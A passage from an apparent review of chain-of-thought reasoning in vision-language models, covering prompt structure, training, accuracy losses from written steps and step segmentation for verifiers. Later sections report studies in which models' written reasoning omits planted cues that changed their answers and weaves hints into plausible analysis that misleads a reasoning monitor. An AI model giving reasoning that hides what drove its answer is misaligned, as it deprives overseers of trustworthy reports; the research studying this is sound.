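Two weaker models also improved in the text test, LLaVA from 25.0% to 33.5% and InstructBLIP from 17.5% to 31.5%. InstructBLIP started below the 25% expected from random guessing. This is possible because, under the scoring rule, a model that always picks option A gets one image in every puzzle wrong and scores zero. Part of InstructBLIP's gain may come from a weaker preference for one option rather than a better understanding of the images.

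GPT-4V sometimes gave a correct description and then a wrong answer, so Wu's team split the task into two requests, one for the description and one for the decision. This raised the text score from 75.25% to 79.50%. Asking the model to analyse both captions before deciding brought the score to 80.00%.

They also gave the descriptions to the text-only GPT-4, which had to choose a caption without seeing the image. It scored 72.25% when it answered directly and 78.75% when it first analysed the options. The descriptions evidently contained most of the information needed to choose a caption. This is encouraging for supervision, because a person reading them has something substantial to check.

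Wu's team compared the staged prompt only with direct answering, so part of the gain could come from writing anything relevant before the answer. An instruction to think step by step might have helped just as much.

Singh, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks*, compared a simple step-by-step prompt with a staged one. The simple prompt, m-CoT (multimodal chain of thought), told GPT-4V to use information from the image to reason step by step and then state the final answer. The staged prompt, v-CoT (visual chain of thought), began with another instruction: "Describe the relevant information from the image needed to answer the question." It also told the model to list all the relevant "artifacts" in the image, which could be concrete, like the highest value of a red line, or abstract, like the presence of a right-angled triangle. The model then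 had to reason from that information. The prompts were otherwise the same.

They tested four kinds of task, using a random 20% of each dataset to save money:

| Task | Questions | GPT-4V alone | GPT-4V with v-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with diagrams (MathVista) | 200 | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 302 | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC) | 80 | 31.2 | 40.5 |
| Database queries from a pictured table (Spider) | 206 | 84.3 | 86.2 |

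According to Singh and colleagues, v-CoT beat m-CoT by 1.1 to 4.7 points. In the early work, this comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of structure alone, since both prompts ask for steps and only v-CoT asks for the visual facts first. But the samples are small. The gain of 1.6 points on MathVista amounts to about three questions, and some of the differences between the two prompts must be of similar size. On the grid puzzles, a different approach scored 51.2%, higher than either prompt. InstructBLIP captioned the image, and the text-only GPT-4 wrote a program from the caption to solve the puzzle.

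Singh's team also read the v-CoT answers. On MathVista, the model often reasoned correctly about a bar chart but used the wrong numbers when it had to estimate the heights of unlabelled bars. In one answer, the model described the image first and noted that the bars had no precise scale markings, but it still misread the chart when it estimated two bars by sight. It added the estimates correctly and got the wrong total.

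### Later tests of structure

For charts, *Charts-of-Thought* (2025) reports the most favourable result. Its prompt goes further than v-CoT's by requiring the model to extract the chart's data, verify it and analyse it before answering. Compared with standard prompts, this raised scores on a chart-reading test by 21.8% for GPT-4.5, 13.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.4% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. The verification stage may explain the size of these gains, because it tells the model to recheck its readings, which LLaVA-CoT's four stages do not. However, the comparison with standard prompts does not separate the effect of these three stages from the effect of writing out steps at all.

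Ji, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, found that simply asking a model to think before answering spatial questions did not help and sometimes made it less accurate, as Kancheti's team later found too. They report that accuracy improved significantly when they used two structured prompts. The first asks for a scene graph, a machine-readable list of the relevant objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The second supplies the image, the question and the scene graph and asks for the answer.

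When Ji's team asked for the scene graph and the answer in one prompt instead of two, accuracy fell significantly. They think the model was skipping ahead to the answer. Wu's team got good results from a single prompt, but with a different model, different questions and a looser kind of description. Both teams did better with two requests than with one. The second request also gives the model another pass over the image, so the benefit may not come entirely from the structure of the text.

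Ji and colleagues tried three other structured formats, in which the model expressed its reasoning as program-like operations, symbols or a visualisation. All three did worse than the scene graph and often worse than direct answering, so a fixed structure evidently has to suit the task.

A preliminary test by Ji's team suggests that even a good description of an image gives a model limited help. The team took computer-generated scenes of simple objects and added details of the objects' shapes, colours and positions to the prompt. Accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 48.8%. It reached 52.3% when they removed the image and kept the text. The model apparently had trouble using the image and the text together, which it must do in a staged answer once it has written the description.

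Step-by-step prompting has shown less benefit on video questions. *Know-Show* (2025) compared prompts with and without step-by-step instructions on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found no meaningful difference. Splitting each question into a sequence of sub-questions did not consistently improve Qwen's results either, and it increased the average time per question from about 9 seconds to 21.

### Separating structure from training

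A model may handle a step-by-step structure better after training on it, so testing prompts alone cannot settle whether steps improve accuracy. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, trained three versions of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the same questions. They used 300,000 worked examples in which GPT-4o, given the correct answer, wrote the reasoning in steps. Each step has a name, a thought and a reflection that links the thought to the image and to earlier steps.

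The first version learned only from the questions and answers. The second learned from unstructured reasoning, which Chen's team made by joining the thoughts from all the steps into one passage. The third learned from the structured steps. These are the results after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning:

| Training data | MathVista | MMStar | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.9 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 44.9 |
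| Questions and answers | 49.1 | 53.9 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| Unstructured reasoning | 51.2 | 54.9 | 66.3 | 57.5 |
| Structured steps | 51.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 57.8 |

Training on answers alone accounts for 10.1 points of the improvement. Learning to write reasoning added 2.5 points, and structure added only 0.3. The structured version also included the names and reflections, which the unstructured text left out, so the 0.3 points is the combined effect of the structure and this extra content. The structured version scored 1.1 points higher than the unstructured one on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions, but 0.2 points lower on MMStar.

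The large first gain comes partly from training on similar questions. Without any written reasoning, the score rose by 16.5 points on M3CoT, which was one of the sources of the training questions, but by only 3.2 points on MathVista, which was not. LLaVA-CoT's results follow the same pattern.

An average difference of 0.3 points is too small to show that structure improves answers, but it suggests that a developer can have the model write clearly separated steps without losing accuracy. This is useful if the developer wants to score each step individually.

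The result may also depend on the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) compared several trained reasoning formats on questions about the relative direction of objects in video. One was a chain of thought written by GPT-5. In others, the model built a map of the scene as part of its reasoning, and in the most elaborate, it also tracked objects from frame to frame and gave them precise coordinates. Carefully designed formats brought modest benefits, but the study concludes that reasoning in text may not be the most effective approach to spatial questions.

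Training a model to reason at length has had similarly mixed effects. Jin and colleagues compared five open reasoning models with the models they were built from and found only modest average gains. They suspect that the training focused too heavily on maths. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained much more, beating the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash by 24.7% on algorithmic puzzles.

On Kancheti's spatial benchmarks, seven of the eight reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below the original model's 62.7%, including the two trained specifically for spatial reasoning (60.7% and 61.1%). The exception, Vision-G1, scored 63.3%. Six of the eight did slightly better with the plain prompt than with the reasoning prompt from their own training. GThinker dropped from 62.5% to 39.4% with the plain prompt because, without its usual instructions, it often produced blank lines until it reached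 its length limit.

Training aimed at perception may help more with such questions. Ji's team compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a version fine-tuned on data about distance, depth and object outlines. On the counting questions in CV-Bench, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 64.2%. The starting figure looks too low, since Kancheti's team measured 70.6% for the same model on the part of CV-Bench that includes counting. Some of the gain may therefore be due to the prompt or the scoring. On three other counting benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.1.

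## Why can writing steps down make an answer worse, and does the answer follow the steps?

Writing steps can make an answer worse because a model that describes an image in words tends to base its answer on the description, even when the description contradicts the image. This accounts for much of the loss of accuracy on spatial questions. It also means that written steps often shape the answer, as a supervisor would hope. But the steps can still leave out what led the model to write them, such as a misleading hint in the question.

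### Length, format and access to the image

Some apparent losses are scoring errors. Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the option letters as its next token, without having it write anything. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, added "Let me think step by step." to questions from the ScienceQA benchmark and compared the letter probabilities immediately afterward. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 80.76% to 45.48%, and it picked the first option 94% of the time. When they let the model write its reasoning before answering, accuracy recovered to 75.24%. Most of the remaining gap could also be due to scoring, because about 5% of the written responses contained no readable answer and were counted as wrong.

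Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, avoids this problem and still finds that writing steps can lower accuracy. The study covers 15 open and six closed vision-language models, on spatial questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes is in front. For a direct answer, the program adds "Answer: (" after the question and takes the more probable letter. For an answer with steps, the model first writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning before the program adds the same text. Writing steps significantly lowered accuracy for six of the eight open models tested on a pool of 2,850 questions, by 1.4 to 9.2 points.

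Neither the extra tokens nor having the answer in the same turn explains why written steps lower scores. Zhang tested the effect of the tokens by replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. When the answer followed in the same turn, one model scored 9.3 points lower, because the filler changed how likely it was to choose each option letter. When the answer came in a new turn, all eight models scored within 2.3 points of direct answering. Moving the answer to a new turn after real reasoning made almost no difference.

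Another possibility is that the model loses track of the image while it writes. Either showing the image again after the reasoning or restating the question recovered at most 0.8 points, and doing both recovered at most 1.5. The remaining possibility is that the content of the reasoning makes the answer worse.

### The sentence that goes wrong

Zhang tracked the probability of the correct option from sentence to sentence in cases where a model was right when answering directly but wrong after writing steps. The probability fell below one half at a single sentence and stayed there, though it had still averaged 0.73 two or three sentences earlier. The sentence where it fell usually stated a spatial relation. On one set of computer-drawn scenes, 88.0% of these sentences contradicted the image, according to two judge models, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from responses that ended correctly.

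In one example, two images differ only in whether a hexagon lies over or under another shape. Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answer changes with the image. When the model writes steps, it describes the hexagon as "on top" and answers yes for both images.

Zhang collected 3,014 cases from seven open models in which writing steps down made the answer worse, all on questions about overlapping shapes. In 57% of them, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model chose the wrong option. The rest stated no relation. Models mostly chose wrongly after a true relation when the question reversed its wording. For example, a model that has written "F is in front of K" must answer yes to "Is K behind F?" Conclusions were wrong 29.5% of the time on reversed questions, compared with 2.4% when the question repeated the written relation.

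The false sentences do not seem to come from a failure to encode the scene. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models at the word expressing the relation, and it recovered the true depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy. However, a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, and pushing the activations in the direction the classifier found did not improve the answers.

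Writing steps down can make an answer worse partly because it changes which visual clues the model relies on. When answering directly, many models use a shortcut and treat the lower of two objects as the closer one. Writing steps weakened this shortcut in all 13 open models tested for it, and some models became more accurate on scenes designed to defeat it. But writing steps can also make a model rely less on a reliable clue, such as which shape's outline covers the other's.

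### Changing the image under a fixed text

A competent reasoner should agree with its own reasoning, so the fact that answers match the written relation proves little. Zhang therefore kept a model's reasoning fixed, removed its conclusion, and changed the image. The clearest version uses 151 photographs with questions about left and right, because mirroring the photograph reverses the correct answer. The measure is

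$$E = P(a \mid \text{original photo}) - P(a \mid \text{mirrored photo})$$

where $a$ is the correct answer for the original. If the answer always follows the image, $E$ is 100 points, and if the answer ignores the image, $E$ is 0. Averaged over seven open models, $E$ was 69.6 points for direct answers and 3.4 points with the model's own text held fixed. In the 125 cases where the written relation was false for the original photograph, having the photograph in view never led the model to correct it.

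Changing the text had the opposite result. When Zhang replaced the first spatial claim with a true one and let the model continue, five of six models scored 14.3 to 34.9 points higher than when they answered directly. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model, scored 99.2% with a true first claim and 17.6% with a false one.

Whether steps help therefore depends largely on whether the model writes more accurately than it answers. Let $D$ be the accuracy of direct answers and $W$ the share of written relations that are true. Let $a_T$ and $a_F$ be the shares of true and false relations with which the final answer agrees. With two options, an answer is right if it agrees with a true relation or disagrees with a false one, so accuracy with steps is $a_T W + (1-a_F)(1-W)$. Subtracting $D$ and rearranging gives

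$$\text{change} = (W - D) + \big[(1-a_F)(1-W) - (1-a_T)W\big]$$

The first part is the model's gain or loss from writing the relation down, and the part in square brackets is its gain or loss from turning the relation into an answer.

On scenes where the front shape was always the larger one, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.0% of questions correctly when it answered directly, but wrote a true relation for only 61.5%. The answers it gave after writing were just 0.7 points more accurate than the relations. Its direct answers may have relied on size, which was enough to identify the front shape in that set. On scenes where neither size nor height was a clue, Molmo-7B-D, another open model, wrote relations that were about 5 points more accurate than its direct answers, but it then lost 17.4 points by drawing the wrong conclusions from them.

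These effects partly cancel on ordinary photographs. On 767 questions from two existing benchmarks, the overall change for the seven models ranged from −3.1 to +1.3 points, and none was statistically significant. Writing steps down can therefore make many individual answers better or worse even when the average barely changes.

### Which models look at the image again?

Zhang ran a similar test on the six closed models, using scenes of overlapping shapes made harder with blur, low contrast and distractors. Each model received its own earlier reasoning, without the conclusion, as a previous turn in the conversation. It then had to answer with only an option letter, for either the original image or a version with the shapes' order reversed. The last column shows the same measure when the model could write new reasoning for each image.

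| Model | Reasoning when giving the letter | $E$, own text fixed | $E$, new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On every call with the reversed image | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra | On 145 of 150 such calls | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | Not reported by the service | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Off | 1.3 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 2.7 | 21.3 |
| HY4 | Set to off, but some calls still reasoned | 4.1 | 44.0 |

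Zhang requested the lowest reasoning setting each service accepted, but Claude and GPT still reasoned before they gave the letter. The table may therefore reflect the effect of hidden reasoning more than a difference between models. Some evidence against this comes from an easier set of scenes, where GPT-6-Astra used no reasoning tokens for 59 pairs of images and still followed the image every time. But the model itself determined which pairs it answered without reasoning, and they may have been the easiest.

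Claude's result also has a limit. On the 17 of 150 questions where its original reasoning was false, $E$ was −52.9. Zhang concludes that the model was detecting that the image had changed, not correcting reasoning that was wrong from the start.

Zhang tried replacing free prose in open models with a machine-readable form, which asked for both objects, their positions, which one was partly hidden and which was in front. Almost all the completed forms were valid. On scenes where size revealed the answer, the forms recovered 13.2 to 19.6 points of the loss from free reasoning in five models. But on scenes without that clue, the entry for the front object was correct only 49.6% to 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The entries largely reproduced the shortcut of treating the lower shape as closer.

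Two prompts that asked for perception first also scored below direct answering on the balanced scenes, by an average of 4.2 and 4.5 points. Ji and colleagues had more success with scene graphs, but only when the model wrote the graph in one request and answered the question in another.

Training worked better in a pilot with one model. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 5,040 examples from computer-drawn scenes. Each example contained an image and some of the model's own reasoning text without its conclusion, and the model learned only to produce the correct letter for the image. In one version, each text came with the image it described, and about 13% of the texts were wrong. In the other, each text was paired with two images that had opposite answers, so it contradicted one of them.

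On the mirrored photographs, with the original text fixed, $E$ rose from 1.3 points to 90.7 in the first version and 93.4 in the second. The loss from writing steps, 3.0 points before training, disappeared in both. With a plain grey image in place of the photograph, the first version followed the written relation on 95.9% of the questions about mirrored photographs, and the second on 57.1%. The first version seems to have learned to use the image when it was informative and the text when it wasn't, and the second to discount the text in part.

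This creates a problem for supervising the steps, because the training rewarded only the final letter. A model trained this way may write a false relation and then answer correctly from the image. Its accuracy improves, but the step is still wrong and now has less influence on the answer.

### Medical images

Medical images might be expected to favour written reasoning, since doctors want reasons as well as answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared two prompts on five sets of medical image questions. One was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The other asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. All seven models averaged lower with steps:

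| Model | Direct | With steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.43 | 59.10 | −3.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.17 | 58.19 | −4.98 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.41 | 61.87 | −8.54 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.42 | 62.09 | −14.33 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.13 | 67.04 | −5.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.47 | 46.22 | −4.25 |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.41 | 57.02 | −1.39 |

The two models built for medicine lost the most. Some of the loss may come from the prompts' different answer formats. Only the direct prompt limited answers to a word or phrase, and some of the questions were open-ended, so a grader using a short reference could have marked down longer answers.

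Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to perception. Lesions can be subtle, and if a model describes one vaguely or wrongly, it bases its later reasoning on that description. They tested this on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks that marks the relevant region of each image. They added the region's coordinates and an expert-level model's description of the image to the prompt. With both additions, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 66.16% to 84.45% with steps and from 71.91% to 84.35% when answering directly. InternVL3-8B and Lingshu-7B also ended with almost identical scores for the two prompts. Hulu-Med-7B improved from 63.24% to 77.85% with steps but stayed well below its direct score of 88.50%.

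This fits Zhang's finding that a true first claim restores accuracy, but it is weaker evidence because a good description may contain the answer, which would make the question easy under either prompt. Other tests give the perception account some independent support. Blurring the images lowered accuracy faster with steps than without, and supplying wrong regions and descriptions severely reduced accuracy with steps. Direct answers lost less accuracy when the image was black or missing, which suggests that some of them relied on clues in the question.

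### Do models forget the image?

An older explanation is that models use the image less as their reasoning gets longer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, call this visual forgetting. They took three models trained to reason at length, interrupted them at commas, full stops and line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, levelled off and then, on two benchmarks that depend heavily on perception, fell by more than 2% from its peak.

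GPT-5 classified 55% of the errors by Vision-R1, one of the models, as perception errors and 33% as logic errors. Stopping the reasoning at some earlier point would have avoided most of the perception errors. This test is generous, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because it counted a correct answer at any stopping point.

They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. The share going to the image fell almost to zero as the reasoning went on. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern across four benchmarks, where the share peaks in the first few tens of tokens and then declines steadily. The decline is smaller but still present in *Remember-R1* (2026), a model trained to counteract forgetting. Some decline is unsurprising, since the number of text tokens keeps growing while the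 number of image tokens stays the same. A falling share doesn't prove that the image has stopped influencing the answer.

Tian's team ran a better test by reinserting the image at four points during the reasoning, and final accuracy rose by about 1.5% compared with ordinary reasoning. Instructing the model to look back at the image also helped, but less.

Zhang's controls rule out forgetting the image as the main cause of the loss in short reasoning, because neutral text of the same length did little harm and showing the image again afterwards barely helped. They don't rule it out for the longer reasoning that Tian's team studied. Zhang also showed the image again only after the reasoning was complete, whereas an image inserted halfway can still change the sentences that follow. Even so, a gain of 1.5% leaves much of the problem unexplained.

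The benefit of stopping early fits either account, since a model stopped before it writes a false sentence has nothing false to follow. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) trained a small detector to recognise from a model's internal activations when the model was ready to answer. Stopping there cut the reasoning by 79.1% on MMStar and 74.5% on RealWorldQA, and raised accuracy by just over 3 points on both.

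### True steps, influential steps and faithful steps

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Researchers have used "faithful" to mean several different things, so it helps to ask separately whether a step is true, whether the answer depends on it, and whether it describes what caused the answer.

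Suppose someone adds "I think it's 37.5%" to the question about the bar chart. The model then writes, incorrectly, that the 2024 bar stands at 55 and calculates 37.5%. The answer may well depend on this misreading, since the correct value would have led to 25%. But the hint caused the misreading, and the steps never mention it. A verifier that compared the steps with the chart would catch the error but wouldn't reveal why the model made it.

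Two early studies of text-only models tested different parts of this question. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the steps report what caused the answer. It planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the answer depends on the steps by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed.

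With images, the truth of a step is the easiest of these to check. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separated the perception steps in a response from the reasoning steps and had other vision-language models compare the perception steps with the image. They found that models can reach correct answers through steps that misdescribe the image. They call this a lack of visual faithfulness, but they measure whether the descriptions are true. Rewriting only the faulty steps reduced false descriptions without lowering answer accuracy.

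Evidence is mixed on whether the answer depends on the written steps. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied models that mix visual material into their written reasoning. Corrupting the visual material left accuracy almost unchanged. They blame the training reward, which encouraged the models to include visual material without checking whether it was correct. In Zhang's experiments, by contrast, a single sentence about a spatial relation often decided the answer.

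Later reasoning steps seem to affect the answer more in some models than in others. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tracked how 18 models' preferred answers developed as they reasoned. The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few, and the rest of the reasoning tended to strengthen that preference. But models trained to reason kept gaining accuracy on diagram-based maths as they used more of their steps, while models trained only to follow instructions changed little.

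### Do the steps mention what changed the answer?

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, adapted Turpin's method to images, using 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. The misleading cues in the text included a hint and asterisks around one option. Those in the image included a written hint, a thicker box around one object, and a swap of the objects' left and right positions. When a cue changed the answer, GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning included the cue as a factor.

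Ordinary models and models trained on reasoning examples almost never mentioned the cues. The second group included LLaVA-CoT, so answering in four named stages did not make it report what had influenced it. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned cues more often, but mostly the obvious ones in the text. Hardly any response named the thickness of a box or an object's position as a reason.

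Some responses did reveal the problem without mentioning the cue. In one, the model correctly described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, but then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader or a program can catch such a reversal without knowing about the cue, though Balasubramanian and colleagues found fewer reversals when the cue was in the image.

Getting a model to mention a cue does not make it resist the cue. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes of coloured polygons that it had answered correctly without any cue. When a mark in the image indicated a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times and did not mention the mark in 40 of those cases. When a written hint also indicated the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times but mentioned neither cue in only 6 cases. Most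 of the explanations named only the written hint.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt, which asked the model to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, the model mentioned a cue every time it followed one, but it still chose the wrong answer in 39, as it had without the extra instructions. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. Asking a model to acknowledge outside influences may therefore make them more visible without reducing their effect.

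Planted hints are artificial, and *Counterfactual Tests* takes a different approach. Its experimenters removed one object from each image, such as a backpack, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|p_k^{\text{original}} - p_k^{\text{edited}}\right|$$

The shift is 0 if the answer probabilities stay the same and 1 if they move entirely from one set of answers to another. If explanations reflect what affects the answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. Across eight open models, the correlation between mentions and shifts averaged 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other when the model reasoned before answering. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, the correlations were 0.303 and 0.264.

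In this test, explanations written after the answer were a better guide to what the model had used than reasoning written before it, even though only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer. The correlations were low in both cases, and the test records only whether an explanation mentions an object, not whether it gives the object the right role. The image editing was also imperfect, and a manual check of 141 examples found the edit and its description correct in 88%.

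Sánchez Villegas's team tested whether a supervisor who reads only the reasoning can tell when a hint has influenced the answer. They used maths problems contained entirely in an image and added text suggesting a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor had endorsed it. A second model then read the reasoning. When asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, it did better on models trained to reason, which mentioned the hints more openly. When asked only whether the answer had come mainly from the text or the image, it did worse on those same models, because their long, fluent reasoning worked the hint into what looked like an analysis of the diagram. Ordinary models produced shorter reasoning that visibly conflicted with the image, which made the hint's influence easier to detect. A smaller check with GPT-5.4-mini as the reader gave similar results.

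## Where does one step end and the next begin?

A verifier that scores steps needs the start and end of each one. A person marking a solution has to know which words a mark applies to, and a program that tests a step by having a model continue the solution needs a point to continue from. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers divide model output and finds no agreed definition of a step, though line breaks seem to be the most common boundary.

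The choice of where a step ends changes what its label means. Labeling a single subtraction "wrong" identifies the mistake, but labeling a whole paragraph "wrong" means only that at least one claim in it is false.

### One answer cut three ways

The misread answer to the bar-chart question has a description (40 for 2023 and 55 for 2024), two calculations (55 − 40 = 15 and 15 / 40 = 0.375) and a conclusion (37.5%). The 2024 bar is actually at 50. The table shows how precisely a "wrong" label could locate this error under three ways of splitting the text into steps. The last column shows the same for an answer in which the model reads both bars correctly but gets the division wrong.

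| Cut | Steps | Misread bar | Faulty division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | Somewhere in the answer | Somewhere in the answer |
| Stages | 3 | In the description, but not which bar | In the reasoning, but not which calculation |
| Sentences | 4 | In the description, but not which bar | In the division |

Splitting the stages into sentences does not isolate the misread bar, because the model put both readings in one sentence. Free prose can make this worse by putting the subtraction in the same sentence as the readings. A single label on "The value went from 40 to 55, so it grew by 15" cannot separate a perception error from an arithmetic error.

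The number of steps also affects the score of the whole answer. If a verifier again gives the description 0.2 and every other step 0.9, splitting the answer into four sentences instead of three stages raises the average from 0.67 to 0.73 and lowers the product from 0.16 to 0.15. With eleven good steps and the same bad one, the average would be 0.84 and the product 0.06. Averaging makes the error look less serious as the number of steps grows, while multiplying penalises longer answers. Using the lowest step score would give 0.2 in all three cases.

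### Line breaks and sentence ends

Before collecting step labels in 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. A program could then separate the steps, and people could label them one at a time.

Researchers now often apply the same rule to models not trained this way. It works to a degree because models such as DeepSeek-R1 tend to leave a line break between thoughts anyway, as Belkhiter and colleagues observe. They considered splitting at every sentence but rejected it because a step in a mathematical argument can take several sentences. Their steps were still short, averaging 28 to 46 tokens depending on the model and the questions.

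*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) rewards perception and reasoning steps separately, so it has to divide answers about images into steps. It starts a new step at each line break or after punctuation that ends a sentence, such as a full stop followed by a space. Yoon and colleagues describe this as the usual rule, and they adopted it because it is simple and because an earlier method they wanted to compare with had used it.

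Two of the published examples show how the splitting rule can fail. One step reads "Substituting these into the formula for the average value, we get:" and ends before the formula, so a marker has little to judge as right or wrong. Another step contains two sentences, an observation that the Moon is at a position labelled "Midnight." and an inference that the time is midnight. The rule probably failed to separate them because the first full stop is followed by a closing quotation mark instead of a space. The model that classified the steps labelled the whole step visual perception.

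A limit on the number of steps can also create odd units. To save money, Wang and colleagues allowed at most twelve steps per solution in the VisualPRM training set and merged steps evenly when there were more. A solution of 24 steps would become twelve pairs. This merging ignores content, so a pair might join a correct reading of one bar to an incorrect reading of the next. They do not specify how they first divided the solutions into steps.

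Some steps in the set contain no reasoning. In a solution about the date in a scanned letter, one step is just the heading "Steps broken down:". It scored 0.125 because two of 16 continuations from that point reached the right answer. The step before it scored 0.1875, or three of 16, and a difference of one continuation is most likely chance. The main VisualPRM rule counts any score above zero as correct, so the verifier is trained to treat the heading as a correct step even though it makes no claim. Wang's team also tried labelling each step by whether it raised or lowered the score, and that rule would have marked the heading as harmful.

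Their test set, VisualProcessBench, handles such cases better because people labelled its steps and had a third option, neutral, for steps that involved no reasoning or added no information. They used it for 2,674 of the 26,950 steps, including one that contains only a heading for the roots of a function. Wang and colleagues exclude neutral steps when they calculate a verifier's score, so about a tenth of the steps don't affect it.

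### Having a model mark the steps

A prompt can ask the model to mark where steps begin and end, with headings such as the "Step 1" format that Deng and colleagues used or with a special marker between thoughts. Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable, because models are not pre-trained to do it, and inefficient, because the markers add tokens. If the model omits a heading, a program that looks for headings will merge two steps without signaling an error. The larger LLaVA model in Sharma's experiments had trouble with a template of only three headings.

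Fine-tuning makes the markers more dependable but adds a training stage. Chen and colleagues, for instance, trained their model to write special tokens that delimit its structured steps. Yoon and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an existing model without first training it on worked examples, so they could not rely on a learned format.

Another option is to have a second model divide the finished text. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the First Error* for text-only maths models that reason at length. They objected that cutting at blank lines breaks up thoughts that belong together and, on long answers, creates so many steps that labelling them becomes expensive. They took about 2,000 existing solutions, replaced every line break with a space and had a language model divide the text again. Each new step was meant to keep related sentences together and be a distinct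 piece of reasoning, and the team limited the number and length of the steps. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these solutions so that it would write text with such boundaries by itself.

These steps are far larger than those produced by line breaks. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, solutions in Yang's format averaged 12,908 tokens and 25.8 steps, or about 500 tokens per step. One of the models that Belkhiter's team studied wrote AIME solutions of almost the same length, but line breaks divided them into an average of 469 steps of about 28 tokens. The steps therefore differ in size by a factor of about 18, though the comparison is rough because the models and problem sets differ. Labelling 469 steps by hand would take far longer than labelling 26, but a person told that a 500-token step is wrong still has to search it for the error.

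### Cutting where the model is least certain

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, argue that line breaks and fixed lengths seldom coincide with the points where a solution could go one way or another. Their method finds these points from the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. The confidence of the $i$-th token is

$$c_i = p(s_i \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question and $s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}$ are the tokens already written. Wherever $c_i$ falls below a threshold, the program places a boundary. In "15 / 40 = 0.375", for example, the model might be nearly certain of everything up to the equals sign and much less certain of the result, so the boundary would fall at the result.

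Liu's team collects the confidence values from all the sampled answers, then sets the threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it. They justify the figure by citing Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. The analogy is loose at best, and another percentage might work as well or better.

In maths solutions written by a fine-tuned Mistral model, formulas made up 3.85% of the tokens but 21.03% of the step boundaries placed at points of uncertainty. Conjunctions accounted for another 29.00% of the boundaries. Line breaks accounted for only 2.70%, slightly less than their share of the tokens, which supports the argument that they are poor places to divide steps. But when a Llama model wrote the solutions, line breaks made up 2.47% of the tokens and 6.69% of the boundaries. How well line breaks match points of uncertainty therefore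 depends on the model.

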